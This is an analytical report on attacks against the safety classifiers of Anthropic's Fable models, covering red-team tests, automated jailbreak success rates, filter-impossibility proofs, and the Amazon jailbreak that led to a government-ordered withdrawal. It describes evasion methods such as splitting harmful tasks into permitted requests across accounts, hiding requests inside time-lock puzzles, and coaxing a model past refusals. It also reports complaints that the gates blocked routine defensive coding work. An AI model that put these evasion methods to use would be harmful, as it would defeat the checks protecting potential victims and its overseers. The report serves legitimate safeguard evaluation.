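Before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The launch tests neither confirm nor refute this. The institute got single answers within hours, but Anthropic published the institute's findings before the institute had a reliable attack on long tasks. Trajectory Labs worked for longer, but mostly on a stand-in for Fable 5.

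The forecast is also fairly modest. If the gate lasts only several days, a skilled team that keeps working can expect to get through within a week or two. After that, protection depends on how quickly Anthropic notices the attack and repairs the gate. The company appears to accept this, since it promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and a different standard

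In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and said the same was still true of Fable 5. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, but also easy to obtain, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that a few experts found after a month's work and kept secret would probably not count as critical.

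Trajectory Labs looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 and found none. It spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete working exploit by itself, but the testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed these and concluded that one was permitted work, in which the model had found and patched a flaw. It concluded that in the other ten, Fable 5.1 had given only help that Anthropic's rules allow, without seeing the target or the overall aim. Six of these ten led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

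It is debatable whether those four were failures of the gate. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 provided no uplift. But this is an expectation, not a test result. If Fable 5.1 saved the attacker real time, it contributed to the attack even though the gate applied its rules correctly.

The other outside results were better for Anthropic. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan tried an automated attacker, Shade, on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. Shade got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In 24 separate scenarios, each with a known flaw in a code file, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which the rules permit, but not to produce a working exploit.

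Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The new scores can't be compared with June's 5% because the company had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. Its account of the September robustness tests doesn't mention any by the UK institute, which had made some of the quickest progress against Fable 5.

Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, were as robust as before even though they blocked much less. Help Net Security reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described the new cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5. The UK institute and two other organisations tested what the underlying model could do before its release, which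 is different from attacking its gate.

A better classifier could achieve both, but this is hard to show by experiment. Suppose attackers break a gate once per 1,000 hours of work, and a new version doubles that rate. Testers would need to attack each version for roughly 20,000 hours to have a good chance of noticing. The June results don't settle the question either, because they come from a gate that Anthropic deliberately made strict. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

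### Cheap automated attacks on three models

Nicola Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a much larger automated study. The first version appeared in June 2026 and covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1. In each case, the attacker was an open-weight model without safeguards that ran on local computers. It had 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories and could only send text to the Claude models and read their replies, as an ordinary programmer would.

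| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search that adapts to the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of the above together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises that anyone can copy | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Each percentage is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. The successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement and no human expert. But some attacks were expensive at this scale, and Franco abandoned one type against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

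These figures look far worse than Anthropic's, but they mostly measure attacks that Fable's special gates are not meant to stop. The ten categories include hate speech, misinformation, copyright infringement and medical advice, where the main defence is the model's training to refuse. On exploit development and ransomware, which the gates do cover, attacks on both Fable models had success rates near zero, while Opus 4.8 resisted them noticeably less well. This fits the results of Anthropic's automated attacker.

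The models' response rates also suggest that the gate helped protect Fable 5. Under the adaptive search, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of attempts and Fable 5 only 56%. Among the prompts they answered, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore did better against this attack mostly because it answered less often. Blocks by the gate would produce this pattern, though some of the missing answers may have other causes.

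Fable 5.1 did worst overall. Franco ran two types of attack on all three models, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model, so chance can't explain the gap. But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so some of the gap may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker target. Any comparison over time will have this problem, because the models that attackers can download keep improving too.

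The results also depend on who judges success. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three AI judges, and the strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 more than 11% of the time. One judge had confirmed nearly every suspected jailbreak, so often only one of the other two had to agree. Franco then switched to five judges from different companies and required four of them to agree. The attack's success rate fell to 8.5% for the same answers from the same model.

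### What 1,000 hours without a break can show

Many of the results for Fable's gates are zeros: no universal jailbreak, no working exploit, no harmful answer. How reassuring a zero is depends on the amount of testing behind it. If breaks occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of finding none is

P(no break) = e^(−λT)

- λ (lambda) is the true rate, in breaks per hour of attack.
- T is the number of hours that the testers worked.

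We set this chance to 5% and solve for λ to find the highest rate consistent with finding no breaks. The answer is very close to 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 hours, it is 0.003 breaks per hour, or one break per 333 hours. At that rate, testers would find nothing in 1,000 hours one time in 20. A higher rate would make that result rarer, so we have 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.003 breaks per hour.

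The public bounty for Fable 5 is almost exactly this example, with about 1,000 hours of work and no universal jailbreak. That result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 333 hours or one per 100,000 hours, so a test of this size can't distinguish a good gate from an excellent one.

The difference becomes important when many people attack. Suppose the rate really is one per 333 hours. A person who spends 10 hours on the gate has a 3% chance of success. If 100 people each spend 10 hours, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Among 10,000 such people, we should expect about 300 successes, and if even one of those people publishes the method, others can use it. To show that breaks occur no more than once per 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours of attacks without a break, or 30 times the effort of the public bounty.

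In Anthropic's 2025 tests, attackers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. Finding one in the 3,700 hours of the later public challenge therefore doesn't show that the revised version was weaker.

The rule's main weakness is that it counts every hour of attack equally. An hour from an expert who has broken similar systems is a much harder test than an hour from a beginner trying old tricks. The limit of one per 333 hours therefore applies only to attackers who resemble the bounty's participants. The UK institute succeeded with single questions in a few hours, and the universal jailbreaks for the cascade came from experts outside the bounty. More hours from the same kind of participant would do little to correct this.

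### Testers have less freedom than attackers

Anthropic acknowledged several shortcomings of the Fable 5 bounty. Participants had no direct programming access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. Anthropic's own automated attacker could too, but it was only as skilled as Opus 4.7. The private contest did use the real Fable 5, but its identity checks and short duration kept the number of attempts low.

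Using Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 also adds some uncertainty, because the two models have different probes. The probes were trained on the same data and probably behave similarly, but an attacker might find a weakness in one that the other lacks. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well Fable 5's probe resists attack.

Pay affects how long people keep trying. Bounty hunters who find nothing usually earn nothing, so many will give up on a strong gate and look for easier bounties. Anthropic continued its private contest with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged. A criminal or an intelligence agency that needs one particular capability has a stronger reason to continue than a bounty hunter who can move on to another contest.

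Finally, the developer decides much of what the public learns. Anthropic hired most of the testers, wrote most of the tasks and published the results in its own system cards. The UK institute chose how to test and wrote its own summary, but it still depended on Anthropic for early access to the safeguards. Other outsiders can often judge only the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the Fable 5 card was, without testing the models. After the launch, people outside Anthropic's tests could also attack the product. A report by Amazon researchers, which Anthropic later reviewed with the US government, soon had much larger consequences than any planned test.

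Some of these differences make the gate look weaker than it is. Participants in a bounty can trigger the gate thousands of times without losing their accounts or attracting police attention. Someone who attacks the real product has to avoid detection while learning what works, because Anthropic searches its stored traffic for new jailbreaks. An attack that takes a tester 100 hours of trial and error may take a criminal longer, or may end when Anthropic closes the account.

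## Could a filter ever be made unbreakable?

Skilled testers have kept finding ways past the gates, and some researchers argue that no gate can be perfect, however much developers improve it. They give four reasons: a filter (their usual word for a gate) can interpret less than the model it guards, a request doesn't show why someone wants the answer, harmless answers can add up to something harmful, and attackers can adapt. All four are at least partly true, but they don't establish how much a good gate can achieve.

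### A filter that understands less than the model

A filter uses much less computing power than the model, so the model may be able to work out what a request means when the filter can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases a mathematical proof on this gap.

The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver starts with a number and squares it again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

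s = r^(2^t) mod n

- r is the starting number.
- n is the product of two large secret prime numbers.
- t is the number of squarings, which sets how long the puzzle takes.
- s is the result, which unlocks the message.

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 4, the squarings give 4, 16, 25 (the remainder when 256 is divided by 77) and 9 (the remainder for 625), so s = 9. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use this to skip most of the work. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody else knows a shortcut. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before.

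Suppose a filter can run 10,000 steps on each request and the model can run a million. If a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that takes 500,000 squarings to solve, the model can read it but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these harmful prompts from innocent ones. Such a filter could stop the harmful prompts only by rejecting innocent ones too.

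They proved a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. But the result applies to answers whose harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise, so this result is less of a problem for gates like Fable's.

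### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that outside filters that use little compute fail for some models. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it solves puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and Ball and colleagues acknowledged that this may seem contrived. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), defends the approach by arguing that an outside body that imposes a filter needs it to work for every model, so one model it fails on is enough to show that it doesn't. This is a good argument about regulators, but Anthropic only needs a filter that works for its own models.

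Weaknesses that look artificial can also turn out to be real. The 2025 version cites a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum software that experts had considered theoretical. In small experiments added in the 2026 version, Meta's filter Llama Guard let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and 66% to 88% when the researchers used attacks inspired by the theorem. But they tested a 2024 version of Llama Guard that had no access to the model's activations, so these figures are a poor guide to how well Fable's gates would work.

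The theorem also doesn't establish how much effort an attack takes in practice. Harmful prompts are easy to make for the model in the proof. For a real model, finding one that gets past the filter might take an afternoon or several years, and either would be consistent with the theorem. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore claims more than the proof establishes.

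The proof covers only filters outside the model. Fable's probe reads the model's activations, so it can use what the model has already computed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for this approach in general because external guards have no access to what happens inside the model. If Fable solved a puzzle that hid a request, its activations would presumably reflect that request. The probe might still miss it, since the probe was trained on more ordinary examples. So the proof doesn't rule out a perfect probe, but nobody has shown that one is possible.

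A company could also use a filter as capable as the model. This would be expensive, and the company would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment.

Other impossibility results are more general. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to models that write code. The theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it does something forbidden. They acknowledged that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though recognising malware is hard in practice too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee in general that a guardrail is perfect, even if the guard is itself a language model. Developers can still enforce some particular policies exactly,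 and the paper adds that "none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective".

### The same question from two people

More computing power can't help a filter when the text doesn't contain the information it needs. Suppose 1,000 people ask, in the same words, how a certain piece of malware avoids antivirus software. Of these, 998 want to defend against it and two want to copy it. A filter that reads only the question can't tell them apart. It can block everyone or no one, or it can block half of the requests at random, which stops one attacker and 499 defenders on average.

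Real conversations usually contain more context, such as earlier messages or files, but an attacker can imitate both an honest user's question and the context around it. Blocking everyone can also do harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that people who can't get legitimate information may fail to recognise a danger.

A filter could check the person as well as the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users. In the example, this would help a great deal if most of the 998 defenders were willing to prove where they work. However, a verified employee can still misuse an answer or lose control of an account, and honest people without the right credentials, such as hobbyists and students, would not get those answers.

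### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. The cooking assistant that isn't allowed to discuss desserts would probably explain how to make pastry for a meat pie, how to soften apples to serve with pork, and how long a pie takes to bake. Someone who knows roughly how an apple pie is made can combine these answers into a recipe. As *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes, this attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because each request is harmless by itself.

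A monitor that sees all the requests together has a much better chance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents. On split tasks, the paper's proposed monitors, which judge the agent's actions, reached an AUC of 0.95. This means that a monitor would rate a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one 95% of the time.

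The monitors were much worse at flagging the harm at the right moment. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. A monitor with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a product with millions of users. A language model wrote much of the test data, so real attacks may look different.

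*Magnet* (2026) extends the idea to separate sessions by tracking the capabilities a user builds up over time. Anthropic could run similar searches on its stored traffic, but they would work only if the company knows which requests belong together.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a company can't tell whether several accounts belong to the same person. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of an apple pie recipe. They may belong to three cooks who have never met, or to one person who opened all three. If the company sees exactly the same requests and account details in both cases, any defence has to make the same decisions in both. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because they depend on the requests and contain no information about who later combines the answers.

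A good defence is still possible if attackers get only one try and honest users are easy to recognise. For example, the company can be stricter with new accounts if honest users keep returning to the same accounts while attackers open new ones. But Sun and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. If the defender has to keep refusals of honest users below a fixed low rate, the attackers' chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase, even against an ideal defender.

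They then tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all succeeded within two attempts.

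Sun and colleagues selected tasks that could be divided into permitted parts, and counted an attack as successful once the attacker had every part. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also used tasks designed to be divisible, and broke 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each. These figures therefore don't mean that 99% of dangerous projects can be split up. Some projects may contain a step that is recognisably dangerous however the attacker divides the work. An attacker may also lack the skill to combine the parts, although another AI model could help with that.

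Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts more reliably, making new identities harder to create, or controlling how people use the answers. The first two fit well with identity checks. None of the three would let one company see an attacker's requests to a competitor's model, so an attacker who splits a task between companies would probably still be hard to detect.

### Attackers who adapt

A defender has to stop every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Research on adaptive attacks, such as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), has found that many defences that stop known attacks fail against attacks tailored to them.

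This is a strong argument against a filter that never changes, but developers can adapt too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, bans suspicious accounts and buys jailbreaks on the black market before novices can afford them. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to exceed the company's limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A company that responded within a month would have been fast enough, though this depends on the paper's example settings.

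### The ability lost in a jailbreak

An attacker who gets past a filter doesn't always get the model's full ability, because some jailbreaks make the model work in an awkward way that worsens its answers. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Random guessing would score 25%, so the first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

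*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced models' performance by up to 91%, though some had almost no effect on it. More capable models didn't lose less in its tests, but newer evidence suggests that they do. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest effort setting, lost 7.7%.

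Most of those 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers, so their average matters less than the result for the strongest one. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Trajectory Labs later tried on Fable's safeguards with limited success, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier, depending on the Claude model. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

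The loss may still be useful against longer attacks. It was larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions about facts, and it averaged 40% for Opus 4.6 in a preliminary test on a many-step task. But the tests used harmless questions, and the trend across models suggests that future ones will lose less.

### When an attack costs more than it gains

A gate can be useful without being unbreakable if breaking it costs more than the attacker expects to gain. For an attacker motivated by money, a simple version of the calculation is

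N = k(1 − d)U − hw − b

- N is the attacker's net gain.
- U is the uplift, meaning the extra profit from one use of the unrestricted model compared with the next best tool.
- d is the share of that profit lost because the jailbreak weakens the model.
- k is the number of times the attacker can use the jailbreak before the company repairs the gate.
- h is the hours needed to break the gate, and w is the value of each hour.
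- b is the cost of accounts, including replacements for banned ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is $30,000, the jailbreak loses 20% of it, and the attacker can use it once. Breaking the gate takes 250 hours worth $100 each, and accounts cost $3,000. The attacker would gain $24,000 but spend $28,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. The other rows each change one of these numbers:

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
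|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $24,000 | $28,000 | −$4,000 |
| Jailbreak loses 40% | $18,000 | $28,000 | −$10,000 |
| Jailbreak loses 2% | $29,400 | $28,000 | $1,400 |
| Five uses before the repair | $120,000 | $28,000 | $92,000 |
| Someone publishes the jailbreak, so it takes 5 hours | $24,000 | $3,500 | $20,500 |

In this example, the reuse and publication of jailbreaks matter much more than the ability the model loses when jailbroken. A company can therefore protect itself better by fixing the filter quickly than by hoping that jailbreaks weaken the model.

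Clymer and colleagues measure the cost in time instead of money:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number the attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The attacker's chance of success after a given time is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. The equation means that an attacker facing safeguards can reach the same chance of success, but later.

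Suppose 20 people a year attempt a project that needs 100 answers, and each has a 10% chance of success. At five answers a day, the project takes 20 days, and we should expect two successes a year. If the gate adds 60 days and only one person in ten is willing to spend 80 days, the expected number falls to 0.2, so the gate prevents 90% of the harm even though everyone who persists gets through it.

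These results are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model also describes novices with less than $30,000, while a government can afford far more and a terrorist may not care about making a profit. The approach is weakest where a few answers can cause great harm, because the gate then adds little delay and the company has little time to notice.

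## What happened when a restricted model was opened to the public?

Fable 5 was on sale for less than four days before a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it. A jailbreak prompted the order, though Anthropic said it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic retrained its classifier, brought the model back 19 days later, and has since loosened the model's restrictions three times.

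### From launch to shutdown

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to frustrate some users. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, soon announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said were Fable's standing instructions.

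Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

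The two sides were partly using "jailbreak" differently. Pliny apparently got past the model's training to refuse, which is one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic counted only attacks that get past the gates and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The answers from another model may have been fallbacks to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's review relied on its own usage records, which outsiders can't inspect.

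Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the more consequential claim that its researchers had also found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

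Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic didn't withdraw the model, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

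The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes her account of the research. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. It did respond to an ordinary programming request about the same code, and the researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, working by hand in several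 steps. Anthropic confirmed that the model had identified a number of flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The jailbreak was therefore cheap and needed no special access. The disagreement was about how much an attacker could do with it.

According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced administration officials that jailbreaks unlocking Fable's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

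Anthropic responded by giving the same code to less capable models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration as Fable 5. The jailbreak had made Fable 5 do something the gate was set to block, but only within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless.

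This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have done with a harder target. Publicly known flaws and deliberately planted ones are probably easier to find than an undiscovered flaw in well-tested software. A conclusive test would have used the technique on flaws that Fable can find and other models can't. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its announcement describes no such test.

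If a simple request gets past the restrictions in the first week, it's reasonable for the government to worry about what a skilled attacker could do. But the same reasoning applies to every restricted model, since testers have found narrow jailbreaks for all of them. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models.

Moussouris thought the government had also misjudged who would benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders can't keep up with attackers unless AI models answer such questions. In her own post, she called on the government to lift the controls and restore access for Project Glasswing.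 She and other security professionals signed an open letter to the Commerce Secretary.

Her point about Glasswing is hard to answer. For at least two weeks, the order took Mythos away from all the defenders who were supposed to get a head start with it. Foreign attackers lost Fable too, but if weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the attackers lost little that the report had shown to be dangerous.

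### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

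CyberScoop gave the block rate as 99.9%, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% could matter if an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63% at a 99% block rate and just under 10% at 99.9%. Both chances are probably too high, because a classifier that blocks a request once will usually block it again.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this in its announcement but didn't say how many more. This made an existing problem worse, since security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work.

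The patch probably didn't make anyone much safer, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit without a jailbreak, even though it has safeguards of its own.

Two months later, Anthropic allowed much of what the patch was meant to stop. Since September, anyone has been able to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. In Gray Swan's tests, the model sometimes also wrote inputs that demonstrate a flaw, which Anthropic said its current policy permits. The patch probably did more to end the dispute with the government than to prevent attacks.

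The episode is also a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can fix a gate. About three weeks passed between Amazon's warning and Fable's return, but negotiations with the government took up some of that time. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

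### Does a patch stop the next jailbreak?

The figure of over 99% applies to the technique that the new classifier was trained to stop. It is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different technique that reaches the same result. If someone got an apple cake recipe out of the cooking assistant, the company could teach the gate to recognise that user's wording, which would stop people who copied it but not a user who worded the request differently. Or it could teach the gate to recognise cake recipes however people ask for them, which would stop many attacks that nobody has tried yet.

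Anthropic says it took the second approach and targeted the behaviour. The extra false positives suggest that this is at least partly true, since a classifier that had only memorised one request should not block ordinary debugging more often. But a broader patch can block more honest programmers without catching more attackers.

The little direct evidence on whether patches also work against new attacks is mixed. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its attack to Fable 5's launch safeguards, which suggests that an update can delay attackers without stopping them.

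The September tests of Fable 5.1 are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic had retrained the cybersecurity gate at least once since the launch. The gate stopped Trajectory Labs' testers when they stated what they were trying to do. They got further only by splitting tasks into permitted requests, which took a lot of manual work that they had to repeat for each task. Patching a single technique would do little to prevent this, since no single request breaks the rules.

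Anthropic's automated attacker, however, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. If each patch made the gate much better at stopping unfamiliar attacks, we might expect some improvement over three months. This result doesn't prove that patches fail to help against unfamiliar attacks, because Anthropic was also trying to stop fewer harmless requests in the same period, and doing so without losing robustness may itself require better classifiers.

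A more direct test would leave some attacks out of the training. Suppose a company has collected ten jailbreak techniques. It trains the classifier on nine, measures how often the classifier blocks the tenth, and repeats this with each technique left out in turn. If training on the other nine raises the average block rate for the missing one from 20% to 70%, patches carry over fairly well to other techniques. If the rate rises only to 25%, the company will have to find and fix nearly every technique separately, and how long the gate lasts will depend mostly on how quickly the company hears about new ones.

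### Keeping records and collecting reports

Anthropic's new rule of keeping traffic for 30 days helps it find jailbreaks that nobody reports. Many business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing, and the company admitted in June that the rule had "real costs" with customers.

The records are useful only if they can be searched. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused it, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

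On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The 78% figure measures agreement with another AI system, so it leaves out misuse that both systems overlooked. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a gate, which would interrupt 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. A team searching stored records can tolerate more false alarms, because they don't interrupt anyone's work and reviewers can start with the most urgent cases.

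A search can show Anthropic which accounts to ban and which technique to train against, but it can't take back answers an attacker already has.

Business customers didn't like the retention rule, and Anthropic changed it within three months. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, automated monitors search them there, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. By November, companies including Salesforce and Stripe were testing it privately, according to Help Net Security. Other eligible customers could use the models with no retention until they adopted the new system, while everyone else remained under the 30-day rule.

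Anthropic is temporarily doing without the stored records for those eligible customers, which it described in June as part of its defence. The risk is probably small if these customers are established companies that Anthropic knows well. But an attacker who steals a login from one of them would leave fewer traces.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also made it easier for outsiders to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. These arrangements address one of the problems in June, when the White House heard from Amazon about a jailbreak and had no agreed way to judge its severity.

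### A scale for rating jailbreaks

To provide a common way of judging jailbreaks, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with other Glasswing members. It has four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
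| Breadth | For how many different targets and tasks does it work? | One flaw only | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
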